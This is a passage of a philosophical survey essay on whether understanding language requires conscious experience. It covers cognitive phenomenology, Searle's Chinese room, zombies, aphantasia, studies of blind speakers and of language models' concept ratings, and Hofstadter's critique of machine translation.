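Pitt's argument needs the acquaintance view of introspection, on which people are directly aware of their conscious states and can identify them by how they feel. Alternatively, the brain might have a reliable mechanism that makes you believe you are wondering about the door whenever you are. You would then know your thought without inferring it, and its feel, if it had one, would play no part. Pitt objects, correctly, that this wouldn't be acquaintance with the thought, but people who favour the mechanism don't think we have such acquaintance. *On the Self-Knowledge Argument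 for Cognitive Phenomenology* contains a similar objection to Pitt's argument. Pitt seems to assume that people recognise their thoughts as they recognise what they see, hear or smell, and many of his opponents reject that assumption.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects K1. He thinks that people find out what they are thinking by interpreting their own inner speech, images and behaviour, so quickly and automatically that they don't notice. Pitt answers that inference would lead to a regress, since people would have to identify the thoughts they were inferring from. Carruthers could reply that the interpreting is unconscious and nobody has to identify its steps. Pitt considers this reply and argues that the result would be introspective knowledge in name only, but Carruthers could probably accept that.

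### How much feeling the argument needs

Pitt's conclusion is much stronger than the three-part argument requires. Elijah Chudnoff has formulated the weaker claim that some cognitive states give a person experiences that sensations alone could not produce. This would be true even if there were only one feeling of "getting it", the same for a weather forecast as for a mathematical proof.

In *Introspection, Phenomenality and the Availability of Intentional Content*, Pitt (2011) makes the strong claim that each thought has its own feel. He describes the feel of thinking as a distinct kind, as different from the feel of hearing or seeing as those are from each other. He can say only that thinking that the weather is changing is a bit like thinking that the weather is pleasant, in the way that seeing orange is a bit like seeing red. Some people find it incredible that there could be so many feels,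 but Pitt answers that people can also tell apart an astronomical number of visual scenes.

Premise 1 requires only the weak claim, but that claim must hold for nearly all cases of understanding. Premise 1 would be true if every French speaker had the same feeling of comprehension whenever a French sentence made sense to them.

The strong claim matters more to people who say that the feeling is part of understanding a particular sentence. A feeling that is the same for both meanings of "bank" doesn't distinguish thinking of a river from thinking of money. People can also have a general feeling of comprehension when they have misunderstood. If you wait by the river for a friend who has gone to pay in a cheque, you may have felt all along that you knew what your friend meant.

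### Images, inner speech and emotion

*Cognitive Phenomenology* (Bayne and Montague, 2011) collects chapters from both sides, including sceptical ones by Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, by Jesse Prinz, and by Michael Tye and Briggs Wright. In their review of the book, Mendelovici and Bourget (2013) observe that the sceptics treat the examples in a surprisingly uniform way. The sceptics explain the supporters' cases of felt understanding as mental imagery, inner speech or emotion.

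In *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Prinz accepts that understanding changes experience, but thinks it does so only by causing sensory changes. For example, if you learn that the Swahili word *ng'ombe* means "cow", you will probably picture a cow. If you learn that *habari gani* is a question, you will repeat it to yourself with a rising pitch, and once you know that it means "How are things going?" some replies will come to mind. Meanings also affect emotions. When someone says "I'm very hot", you might be annoyed at their vanity or concerned about the temperature.

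This explains many examples well, but in the same discussion William Lycan asks Prinz why we should think it covers all of them. Lycan cites thoughts that seem to arrive before any words or images, as when someone suddenly remembers an appointment, and the experience of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Prinz finds plenty of sensation in the tip-of-the-tongue case, including frustration and attempts at the first letter. He says he doesn't recognise the sudden thoughts from his own experience. Smithies, however, reports that thoughts about his mother sometimes strike him without his picturing her face, saying her name to himself or feeling any particular affection.

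Strawson asks Prinz to consider three equally fascinating thoughts about different things. If people feel only sensations and emotions, Strawson argues, the three thoughts feel the same apart from the sounds of some inner words, because the feeling of interest is the same in each. Prinz replies that each thought leads to different images and further thoughts. He admits that the hardest cases for him are very abstract thoughts, such as an interesting problem in mathematics that calls up no images.

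Prinz offers further arguments that he hopes will settle the question if introspection can't. One is that a person can imagine a deep blue filling the whole visual field and nothing else, but can't seem to think that the economy is in decline without any words or images. However, we also can't imagine a musical note without some loudness, and pitch is not a kind of loudness. Pitt allows that inner words might be necessary for thinking without being the same thing as the thought.

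Prinz also cites evidence that people know little about their own mental processes. When they choose among three identical objects, they tend to prefer the one on the right and don't realise that its position influenced them. This is evidence that they don't know *why* they prefer it, but they could still be conscious of thinking it's the best.

A better argument for Prinz's view is its simplicity. Everyone agrees that sensations have felt qualities, and nobody has found an undisputed case where two experiences differ only in the thought. If sensations can explain every example, we don't need another kind of feeling. Prinz adds that a single mechanism, attention, might then explain all of consciousness. Bence Nanay, who shares Prinz's conclusion, is wary of that last step. A single explanation would be convenient, but consciousness may not have one, just as respiratory infections can come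 from either viruses or bacteria.

Carruthers and Veillet add an argument from the "explanatory gap". However much we learn about the brain, it still seems mysterious why any of its activity should feel like tasting a lemon. They argue that thought raises no such mystery, and so has no feel of its own. Uriah Kriegel argues that thought does raise it, and therefore has a feel. Arguing from the gap probably won't persuade anyone who hasn't already made up their mind.

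Tye and Wright argue that a thought isn't part of the stream of experience because it doesn't unfold word by word, as the sentence expressing it does when it goes through your head. But listeners do seem to understand more of a sentence as it goes on, and its ending sometimes surprises them.

Michelle Montague accuses the sceptics of leaving out conscious thought. In *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* (2017), she considers the thought that grass is green. If this thought is unconscious and causes an image, the person is conscious of the image, but it doesn't follow that the thought has become conscious too. Montague concludes that we must either accept cognitive phenomenology or deny that there are conscious thoughts, and she finds the denial incredible. Prinz comes close to denying that there are conscious thoughts when he says that thinking is unconscious, and that putting it into words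 is so useful because it gives us something we can be aware of.

### What people report

Psychologists had a version of this dispute a century earlier. In about 1907 Karl Bühler, at the University of Würzburg, read difficult questions and aphorisms to his colleagues, asked whether they understood each one, and then had them describe what had gone through their minds. They often reported that they had understood it without finding any image or inner word that carried the meaning. Edward Titchener, at Cornell University, did not believe in such "imageless thoughts". Even the word "meaning" made him picture the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark. Oswald Külpe, the head of the Würzburg group, defended imageless thought, and according to Prinz, Titchener could only answer that he found none when he looked. Prinz thinks their failure to settle the matter undermined introspective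 psychology as a whole.

Bühler's observers were academics who knew what the dispute was about. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt later developed experience sampling, a method that relies less on trained observers. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random moments, and at each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it. Within about a day, an interviewer goes through the notes with them, trying not to suggest what they should have found.

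In a study published in 2008, Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey used this method with 30 students. They found "unsymbolized thinking", which is having a definite thought without words, images or any other symbols, in about 22 per cent of the sampled moments. In an example from Hurlburt and Sarah Akhter, a woman wonders whether the friend giving her a lift will come in his car or his pickup truck, without any words or pictures in mind. Inner speech was only slightly more common, at about 26 per cent, which is a problem for Prinz's argument that constant inner speech would be puzzling if people had conscious access to their thoughts.

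These reports count against the claim that conscious thinking always involves words or images. They are less direct evidence about understanding a sentence, because a listener always hears words, and the question is whether the listener feels anything else. The students may also have overlooked faint images. Carruthers would say that they were interpreting themselves and mistook their interpretation for an observation. Smithies replies that sometimes there is no image or behaviour from which a person could plausibly have inferred the thought. He adds that if introspection is so misleading, the sceptics can't rely on it when they report finding only sensations.

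The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes disagreements of this kind as evidence that introspection is unreliable, even about current experience. Mistakes about vision are another example. People looking straight ahead can't tell the suit of a playing card held well off to one side, yet many think they see a wide area in sharp detail. They can discover this mistake by trying it with a card, but nobody has a comparable test for felt understanding.

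Mendelovici and Bourget suggest several reasons why careful people might disagree. They may differ about where a vague image stops and a thought begins. Any feeling of understanding is likely to be faint, brief and hard to notice among sights, sounds and emotions. Many philosophers also already hold a theory of consciousness that favours one answer. Strawson suspects that people are usually too absorbed in what they are thinking about to notice how thinking feels, while Prinz suspects that his opponents mistake sensations for something else. Maja Spener, who contributed a chapter on the disagreement to Bayne and Montague's collection, recommends that both sides become less confident.

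It may also be that neither side is mistaken and people simply differ. Hansen mentions this suggestion but says that most philosophers seem to dismiss it, and asks why there are no similar disputes about sensations. But people do differ greatly in how vividly they picture things, and some report no mental pictures at all. Hurlburt and Heavey found that the frequency of unsymbolized thinking varied widely between students. Strawson says he finds it obvious that he has experiences of this kind, and Prinz says he finds it obvious that he doesn't. If both are right about themselves, premise 1 is true of Strawson and false of Prinz, who understands English just as well.

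## Whether there can be understanding without the feeling

Even if Strawson is right that people who understand a sentence normally have an experience of understanding it, over and above any sounds, images and emotions, it doesn't follow that understanding requires the experience. People also blink when they read novels, but blinking isn't part of reading. Yet according to premise 3 of the felt-quality version, someone who lacked the experience would not understand the sentence, however well they used it.

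### From intentionality to consciousness

Premise 3 does not appear in the 1980 article that introduced the Chinese room. There Searle argues that running a program can't produce intentionality, and mentions consciousness only in passing, as one of the things an artificial brain might have if it worked enough like ours. By 2010 he was saying that the argument showed running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the original argument doesn't directly support this. The man in the room is conscious throughout, and the example compares his understanding of two languages.

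Searle had already made the link with consciousness in a 1979 article, though, where he said he believed that only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional ones, and admitted that he didn't know how to demonstrate it. He offered an argument in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (Searle, 1990), which defends what he calls the Connection Principle, that any unconscious intentional state must be accessible to consciousness in principle. You believe that Paris is in France even when you are asleep, and the principle allows for this because the belief can come to mind when you wake up. It does not allow for the unconscious rules that many cognitive scientists think people apply when they work out the grammar of a sentence, if nobody can bring those rules to mind. In Searle's view, there are only brain processes in that case, which are useful but aren't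 about anything.

The argument relies on the fact that people always think of a thing in one way or another. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and doesn't believe that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Searle calls this feature of a mental state its aspectual shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives a simplified version of his reasoning:

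1. All intentional states have an aspectual shape.
2. Only states that are conscious, or that dispose a person to have conscious states, have an aspectual shape.

Therefore all intentional states are conscious or dispose a person to have conscious states.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. A newspaper's database could have separate entries for Superman and Clark Kent, with "can fly" in only one, and return different answers to questions about the two names. Searle would say that the entries are about Superman only because journalists read them that way, but that is what his argument was supposed to prove. Robert Van Gulick objects along these lines that the notion of aspectual shape already assumes consciousness. Martin Davies suggests that Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality, while cognitive scientists need another kind that doesn't depend on consciousness.

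Even if the Connection Principle is true, it requires only that a state *could* become conscious. Someone might understand a road sign without feeling anything at the time. The principle therefore supports the claim that anything that understands must be capable of consciousness, but not the stronger claim that a feeling goes with every act of understanding. The weaker claim may suit opponents of the translator better, because Prinz and Strawson agree that people are capable of consciousness, and the argument would no longer depend on which of them is right about the feeling of understanding. It would still rule out understanding in the IBM 701 if the machine was incapable of consciousness.

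### The real moral of the room

The philosopher Terry Horgan goes further than Searle did in 1980. In a 2013 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that the "real moral" of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires inner states whose felt character is itself about something. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without depending on anyone's interpretation. Your thought that the paint is wet has it, but the words "wet paint" on a card are about paint only because people use and read them that way.

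Horgan's claim belongs to a wider theory of phenomenal intentionality. Externalists start with causal connections between a system and the things around it, and leave consciousness for later, but supporters of this theory start with consciousness. Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, writes that a certain kind of felt character "injected" intentionality into the world, and that states which feel like nothing can then acquire it from those that do. The theory has weak, moderate and strong versions:

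- **Weak:** Some intentional states consist of felt experience.
- **Moderate:** Every intentional state either consists of felt experience or depends at least partly on states that do.
- **Strong:** Every intentional state consists of felt experience.

The weak version is widely accepted. Horgan and Tienson support it with the example of seeing a red pen on a table. The red seems to belong to the pen, and the pen seems to be at a certain place in a room. It is hard to imagine having exactly this experience without it being about anything. They then imagine a being that has always had the same experiences as you. Its experiences represent the same scenes as yours, so it presumably has the same beliefs about what is in front of it and, as a result, many of the same further thoughts, such as wondering whether to cook meatloaf for dinner.

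Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object to the step from experience to belief. They see no adequate reason to think that how things feel determines what a person believes about the things they see, and some reason to doubt that it determines other thoughts. Two people may look at the same straight stick in a glass of water, and only one of them may believe that it's bent. Horgan and Tienson can answer that accepting something has a feel of its own, so the two people have different experiences. But even if the argument works, it shows that having the right experiences is *enough* for having many thoughts, while premise 3 says that it is *necessary*.

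Another argument comes closer to premise 3. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so whatever causes you to think "rabbit" could equally be either. According to George Graham, Horgan and John Tienson, a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth couldn't tell whether we were thinking about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts. Since we do think about rabbits, they conclude that something else must determine which we are thinking about, and propose that the two thoughts feel different.

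This relies on the disputed claim that such abstract thoughts have feels of their own. The Martian's difficulty may also only reflect how little anyone knows about how brains produce meaning. And it isn't obvious that a feeling would help. Kripke considered the suggestion that meaning addition by "plus" is a special experience. He asked how an experience could determine that somebody who had never added 68 and 57 should answer "125" instead of "5". Wittgenstein's pupil might have had a vivid feeling of "+2" when he wrote 1004 after 1000.

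Supporters of the moderate version don't have to accept premise 3 either. According to the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "every" covers only actual intentional states, not all possible ones. Supporters can therefore hold that all understanding on Earth so far has depended on feeling and leave open whether something could understand without it. Kriegel thinks that unfelt states have their intentionality because of how an ideally rational interpreter would understand them, in which case the relevant feelings belong to the interpreter. A translator without feelings could then have a borrowed kind of intentionality. Strawson took a stricter view in *Mental Reality*, where he held that only things capable of experience have intentionality.

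### The green button

Harnad (2011), in *Minds, Brains and Turing*, says that what the man in the Chinese room lacks is what it feels like to understand Chinese. Harnad presented the paper at an online conference, where the philosopher William Robinson replied that there is a simpler answer. Suppose the people outside pass in a note in Chinese telling the man that he can get a hamburger at any time by pressing the green button to the right of the slot. Following his rules, he replies in perfect Chinese that he will press it if he wants one. Hours later he is desperately hungry, but he sees no reason to press the button. Robinson thinks this is enough to show that the man didn't understand the note, and that his feelings about his understanding are "neither here nor there".

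Another participant, Stuart Mirsky, objected that a paralysed person could understand the note and be unable to press anything. Robinson's wording allows for this. A paralysed person who had read the note would believe they had a reason to press the button and could ask somebody else to do it, whereas the man in the room does not know there is anything to ask for. The difficulty from the virtual-mind reply remains. If running the program creates somebody who understands Chinese, that person is not the man, and we can learn nothing about them from his failure to press the button.

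The man lacks both the feeling of understanding the note and the ability to act on it, so his case can't show which of the two matters. A better test is something that has the ability but lacks the feeling, so Robinson takes up a robot from Harnad's paper that talks well, acts in keeping with its words throughout a long existence, and feels nothing. He supposes that it has done his shopping for years and knows about bus timetables and which products are reliable. It tells him that it has connected his new speakers to the receiver, and it has. Robinson finds it implausible that the robot doesn't know what "speaker" means. In his view, feelings matter instead to whether we can wrong the robot. He would be upset if somebody recycled it, but only as he would be about his car.

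Harnad agrees that a robot with all our abilities would probably understand, but for him "understanding" means having those abilities *and* feeling. He expects that such a robot would feel, but that only the robot could ever know this for certain. He also expects that nobody will ever explain how or why it feels, even if they can explain everything it does.

Robinson can explain why understanding is useful and how we find out whether somebody has it, since people who understand the note get the hamburger. His account works less well for some words than for others. If the robot reports that your sister sounded miserable on the phone, it may be able to recognise misery, predict its effects and suggest that you ring her back. But it has never felt miserable or anything else, so it's less clear that it knows what "miserable" means than that it knows what "speaker" means.

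Harnad can explain how the man knows so quickly that he doesn't understand Chinese. The man would know this even in a bare cell with no buttons to press. But Harnad can't explain what the feeling contributes to understanding, since he thinks a complete account of what the robot can do will never include it. He objects that those who equate understanding with ability are settling an empirical question by definition, yet his own view also rests on what he means by "understanding".

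Part of this disagreement is therefore verbal. Robinson and Harnad could agree about everything a robot did, and agree for the sake of argument that it felt nothing, and still disagree about whether to say that it understood. Harnad's usage would be easier to defend if the feeling contributed to understanding, but several imagined cases suggest that it doesn't.

### Meaning-blindness and the number 12

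In the second part of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what a person would miss who didn't experience the meanings of words. Most people can say the word "till" by itself and mean it as a verb, and if they say it ten times over, it seems to lose its meaning and become a mere sound. In notes from the late 1940s, Wittgenstein imagines "meaning-blind" people who have neither experience. They are like someone who can see a drawing as a duck or as a rabbit but never sees it change from one to the other. Meaning-blind farmers would till their fields and wait till noon without mixing up the two words. They would be puzzled only if somebody asked them to say "till" and mean it as a verb. Wittgenstein thought they would be missing very little, and that the meaning of a word is not an experience people have when they say or hear it.

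A defender of premise 3 can reply that these people lack only an odd experience of isolated words. Listening to the weather forecast may feel the same to them as it does to any other speaker of the language. The case refutes premise 3 only if we add that they don't experience understanding in conversation either, and the defender may then deny that they understand or that there could be such people.

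Prinz may be a real example of someone who understands without the feeling. He reports that he has only sensations, images, inner speech and emotions. If he is right about himself, the distinctive feeling of understanding is not necessary for understanding English. The defender has to say that Prinz has the feeling but overlooks it. But his case doesn't count against a broader version of premise 3, that understanding requires *some* conscious experience, since he has many.

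The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which somebody asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer "12". Your brain has done the usual calculation, but your experience was of hearing and understanding a question about the sum of 10 and 14. By ordinary standards you understood the question, since you answered it correctly and would do the same with any other sum. But if the experience determines what you understood, you understood a question about 10 and 14, and "12" is the wrong answer to it.

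We can extend the example by supposing that every number you hear or say feels like its double. Your mistake will never show in addition, because when you say that 5 and 7 make 12, it will seem to you that you are saying that 10 and 14 make 24, which is also true. But when you say that five sevens are 35, it will seem to you that you are saying that ten fourteens are 70, when they are 140. If you notice the mistake, you will hesitate or protest, and other people will find out that something is wrong. If you never notice, it is hard to believe that the experience plays any part in your arithmetic.

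Some people's experiences do seem to give them the answers. Daniel Tammet, who can recite thousands of digits of pi, reports seeing colours that reveal the next digit. The encyclopedia suggests that an unconscious calculation may produce both the digit and the colour.

Horgan and Tienson would say that the feel of a conscious thought can't be separated from what the thought is about. On their view, you did think about 10 and 14, and your brain produced the right answer without you, much as a person may give a sensible reply while half asleep. Searle could deny that the case is possible, since he holds that brain processes cause experiences, so if your brain was doing exactly what it usually does when you understand "5 and 7", you would have had the usual experience.

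### Zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that looks, talks and behaves like an ordinary person but has no conscious experience. A zombie would press the green button when it needed food. If understanding requires feeling, zombies don't understand what they say. But nobody could tell a zombie from anyone else, so nobody could tell who understands English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that predators, mates and fellow members of the tribe couldn't have told either, so natural selection couldn't have favoured people who really understood. There therefore seems to be no real difference between understanding English and behaving exactly as if you did.

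One of several replies from defenders is that something can be real even if nobody can detect it. No one will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had a headache on a particular morning in Gaul, but either he did or he didn't. Searle made a similar point in 1980 in response to the objection that we know other people's minds only from their behaviour. He said the issue was what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do.

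The point about natural selection is weaker than it looks, because useful traits often bring others with them. Natural selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and haemoglobin happens to be red. Brains that are good at language may likewise happen to produce feelings. This would explain how the feeling could have evolved, but it also makes the feeling look optional. Octopus blood is blue and carries oxygen with copper instead of iron, yet biologists still call it blood. In the same way, something that lacks the feeling might still count as understanding.

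Searle can also deny that the difference would be undetectable. He thinks that consciousness depends on the physical and chemical powers of the brain, so something that behaved like a person without being conscious would have to be different inside. He accepted that we couldn't help attributing a mind to a robot that behaved just like us, until we learned that it was only running a program. But nobody knows which physical differences matter. If a visitor from another planet learned English and chatted to us about the journey, it would be strange to withhold judgment on whether the visitor understood until we had examined its brain. Steven Pinker mentions a science-fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because they have discovered that human heads are full of meat.

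In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 exchange with two chatbots, Harnad says that he is as confident that language models don't feel as he is that people do, and that his confidence comes from empathy rather than argument. He suggests that other people's empathy might mislead them because, until recently, only humans could hold a conversation, so people never evolved "cheater protections" against other things that talk. Harnad admits that empathy is fallible. If people's feelings about talking machines evolved in a world without such machines, those feelings are poor evidence that a language model has experiences, and it's not clear that Harnad's are much better evidence that it has none.

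Dennett doesn't think we understand the question well enough to ask it. In a reply to Searle in The New York Review of Books, he rejects the conviction that we know what we are talking about when we speak of "that feeling", even when the feeling is pain. If he is right, we shouldn't assume that we can remove the feeling from a person and leave everything else as it was.

The encyclopedia concludes that if machines come to use language as well as people in all contexts, "real" understanding will add nothing to the purposes for which we use language. This is true of many purposes. Someone who needs a contract translated into Portuguese has no reason to care what the translator feels. Feeling matters much more to someone who wants a friend to understand them, or who wonders, as Robinson does, whether it would be wrong to take the robot apart.

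### One neuron at a time

Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, applied the objection to your own brain. In his example, surgeons replace its cells one by one with computer chips, each of which responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. Pylyshyn says that, if Searle is right, you would "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now" but would eventually stop meaning anything by it, and what other people took for words would be only noises to you.

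The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version in which Searle himself operates artificial neurons in a man named Otto. Surgeons install them because a disease is destroying Otto's own neurons, and Searle controls them by radio from the Chinese room, although neither man knows it. When a light goes on, Searle looks up what to do and turns some valves, and one of Otto's artificial neurons fires just as the old one would have. By the end, Searle is running most of Otto's brain. Nobody else notices any change in Otto. The question is whether Otto will notice, and if so when.

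It is hard to say when Otto would stop understanding English. If it happened all at once, a single neuron would have made the difference. If it happened gradually, there would be a time when Otto only half understood the word "hamburger" but could still order one fluently and would insist that he understood the word perfectly. A defender can fairly reply that there need not be an exact moment, since a man can go bald one hair at a time although no single hair makes him bald. But a balding man can see his loss in the mirror and mention it, while Otto has no way to remark on his, since his brain sends the same signals to his mouth as before.

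Chalmers uses cases like this to argue that the silicon brain would have experiences too. He finds it implausible that you would lose your experiences during the gradual change, or that they would come and go if somebody kept switching you back and forth between neurons and silicon, without your ever noticing. On his view Otto keeps both the feeling and the understanding, so the argument challenges the idea that a machine can't satisfy premise 3, but not the premise itself. The argument also applies only to machines organised like a brain, and the IBM 701, with its codes for coal and angles, was not organised that way.

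Searle discussed such operations in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and treated their outcome as an empirical question. He thought your experiences might survive, but he also described the possibility that you would slowly go blind while your behaviour stayed the same. In that case, the doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you can't see anything, but you hear your own voice say, out of your control, that you see a red object in front of you.

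This horrifying story makes less sense on reflection. A wish to cry out would normally involve different brain activity from calmly reporting a red object, and the chips are doing exactly what the neurons did when you calmly reported one. Your new thoughts about going blind would have to occur without any corresponding change in the pattern of signals. Searle can accept this, but it is awkward for someone who thinks the brain produces thoughts.

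### Knowing a fact and grasping it

In these cases, the feeling seems to make no difference because we imagine that the person's behaviour stays the same without it. Bourget's *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* gives cases in which experience seems to add something to what a person already knows. In one, Tara, a twelve-year-old who is good at mathematics, reads in a reliable book that the sun's volume is 1.3 million times the earth's. She believes it and can draw many correct inferences from it. Then she finds a scale drawing of the two, and for the first time appreciates how big the sun is.

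Another of Bourget's cases adapts a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and can't imagine colours. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she comes to grasp what she already knew. Bourget doubts that this is because she can now reason better about colours. If anything, seeing them might distract her for a while. He concludes that, with some qualifications, grasping something is having it in consciousness.

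Bourget thinks that understanding requires grasping, so he accepts something like premise 3. But he also holds that people can think, believe and know things without grasping them. It would be odd to say that Tara didn't understand the *sentence* in the book. She could have translated it, explained it to a friend and corrected a misprint in it. She lacked a vivid sense of the fact it states, as most people do for most of what they read about astronomy. If the rule-following translator lacks only what Tara lacked, it may understand sentences about the sun as well as she did.

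### Readers without images and speakers without sight

Mary is imaginary, but some real people have never seen a colour. Others can't picture one because they have aphantasia, the inability to form mental images voluntarily. People with aphantasia still read novels and newspapers.

Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021), in *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, tested how people with aphantasia respond to frightening stories. In a dark room, 22 people with aphantasia and 24 people with ordinary imagery read short scenarios, such as one about a shark attack, while sensors measured how much they sweated. Sweating increased in the people with imagery as the story went on, but hardly changed in those with aphantasia. When the participants looked at frightening photographs instead, both groups responded. This suggests that people with aphantasia aren't generally unemotional, and that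 mental images cause much of the fear that readers feel. Laura Speed and colleagues (2024) likewise found that readers with aphantasia were less absorbed in a short story than other readers.

Neither result shows that people with aphantasia failed to understand what they read. A reader can know what the shark is about to do and remain calm. The experiments fit Prinz's view that sensory images account for much of what understanding feels like, but they make it harder to argue that these images are part of understanding itself.

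The philosopher John Locke thought that people born blind could learn facts about colours, such as that marigolds are yellow, without really understanding colour. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, compared 25 people born blind with 22 sighted people. The participants judged how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. The verbs included verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", verbs of giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glow", and verbs of touch, hearing, sound and movement. For the visual verbs, the researchers could not distinguish the two groups' judgments. Both groups separated looking from touching and listening, brief looks from long ones, and steady light from flickering light. The groups differed more on verbs of touch and sound, where the blind participants agreed with each other more closely than the sighted participants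 did.

A later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021) by Kim, Aheimer, Bedny and colleagues, tested Locke's claim more directly. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups inferred that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants were less sure of the isolated facts but understood quite well what colours do and why things have them, which is nearly the opposite of what Locke claimed.

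These results count strongly against the claim that people can understand a word only if they have had the experience it describes. They don't refute Bourget, who could say that the blind participants know a great deal about red without grasping what it is like. They also don't show that language alone is enough for understanding. A person born blind can learn what staring is partly from having felt for something with their hands, or from other people's complaints about being stared at.

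Language models have neither sight nor touch, so they can be compared with people, who have both. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words by models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ratings by people. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with about 3,500. Some scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is. Others concerned how much people experience it through each sense, or use each part of the body when they deal with it.

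The models' ratings matched people's best on the scales that had little to do with the senses, less well on the sensory ones, and least well on those about movement. So text seems to carry less information about how people smell flowers or kick balls than about whether they like them. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to the human ratings on visual scales. The models are several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

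This doesn't show that understanding requires feeling. A camera can supply information about colours whether or not the system that receives it experiences anything, so the improvement with images doesn't show that the models had visual experiences. A poor rating for the smell of roses could come from a lack of data about smells. Sighted people with no sense of smell might also rate roses unusually, even though they would understand the word.

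Lacking the experiences of one sense is very different from lacking all experience. The blind participants could still hear, touch and think, and they may have had the same feeling of understanding at the word "sparkle" as anyone else. The readers with aphantasia could see the page. If language models have no experiences at all, they are closer to the case that the broader version of premise 3 covers. But they also lack other things, such as bodies and childhoods, so if a model failed, we couldn't tell which lack was responsible. If a model never failed, Harnad would say that it had the abilities but still lacked the feeling, while Robinson would ask what more anyone could want from it.

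## What a word calls up in the mind

In the 2018 essay, Hofstadter complains that a translation program goes from words to words without passing through any ideas. Before he writes, he waits for the ideas in the original to call up a halo of related scenarios. Longreads' *translation is messy* (2018) quotes him as saying that the ideas, not the words, "slosh back and forth" in his mind.

*Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (2018) repeats one of Hofstadter's test passages, about a house where everything comes in pairs: his car and her car, his towels and her towels, his library and hers. In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so a word-for-word translation has *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which could mean "his car and his car". Someone who has imagined a couple with two cars will notice that the contrast is gone and can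 restore it by adding *à lui* ("his") and *à elle* ("hers").

Sometimes the associations needed to understand a word include history. In *South Study Walking*, Hofstadter (2018) compares his own English version of a passage by the Chinese playwright Yang Jiang with Google Translate's. The title is a literal translation of the name of a Qing court post, in which "walking" meant serving in the emperor's Southern Study.

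A reply published the same year, *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), objects that people also process text, using what they know. On this view, Hofstadter's real complaint is that Google Translate lacked a person's common sense and experience. That seems right about the Qing post, but having knowledge available is different from having it come to mind when it's needed. An encyclopedia contains the fact about the Southern Study, but a translator who doesn't suspect that "walking" is a title won't look it up. Association would explain why a well-read translator can recall the fact without looking it up.

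### Cut off from his memories

The man in Searle's Chinese room has eaten hamburgers. When he reads an English story about a customer who storms out over a burned hamburger, he may remember a bad meal of his own, which helps him understand the customer's reaction. The philosopher Jason Ford argued in 2010 that the room isolates the man's memories from the Chinese symbols. The characters for "hamburger" remind him of nothing, and he can give perfect answers about the burned hamburger without thinking of food.

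Ford was replying to the computer scientist William Rapaport, who had compared the room with the childhood of Helen Keller. Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two. Her teacher spelled words into her hand, and at first she copied the finger movements without realising that they were names. Rapaport thinks she came to understand language by connecting her inner symbols for words with those for things, and that a computer could do the same. But Keller could feel water running over one hand while her teacher spelled "water" into the other, so she could connect the word with her experience of water. The man in the room is given the characters without the things they stand for. In *Yes, She Was!*, Rapaport (2010) answers that Ford misunderstood his theory. The two also disagree about whether Rapaport and Searle mean the same things by "syntax" and "semantics".

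Whoever is right about Keller, Ford's point makes the association version of the argument more plausible because it specifies which associations matter. After years in the room, the man might come to expect one character whenever he saw another. These would be real associations, but they would help him no more than thinking of *fehér* on seeing *ló* helped the reader of the Hungarian manual. He would still lack links from the characters to what he remembers about the world.

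### Bread and butter

Psychologists have mostly studied associations between words, because they are easier to measure. The best-known theory is spreading activation, which Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus published in 1975. It treats memory as a network in which each concept is a "node" and links join related concepts. When you read "lion", its node becomes active and some of the activation spreads to linked nodes, with more passing along stronger links. "Tiger" receives a good deal, and "stripes" receives a little through "tiger". You need less information from the page to recognise a word whose concept is already partly active, so you should recognise "tiger" faster just after reading "lion".

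The theory also describes how people search their memory. Activation spreads from two concepts until the paths meet, and the meeting point shows how the concepts are connected. Collins and Loftus took this idea from Ross Quillian, who had proposed it in the 1960s as a way to build human memory into a computer. People now say that machines lack such associations, and a computer could follow Quillian's design without having the associations a person has.

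In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) had already measured how association affects reading. They showed twelve high-school students two strings of letters, one above the other. The students pressed "yes" if both were English words and "no" otherwise. Some pairs were common associates, such as "bread" and "butter" or "nurse" and "doctor". The researchers made the unassociated pairs by swapping partners, which gave "bread" with "doctor" and "nurse" with "butter", so the same words appeared in both conditions. They made the non-words by changing letters in real words, turning "mark" into "marb", for example.

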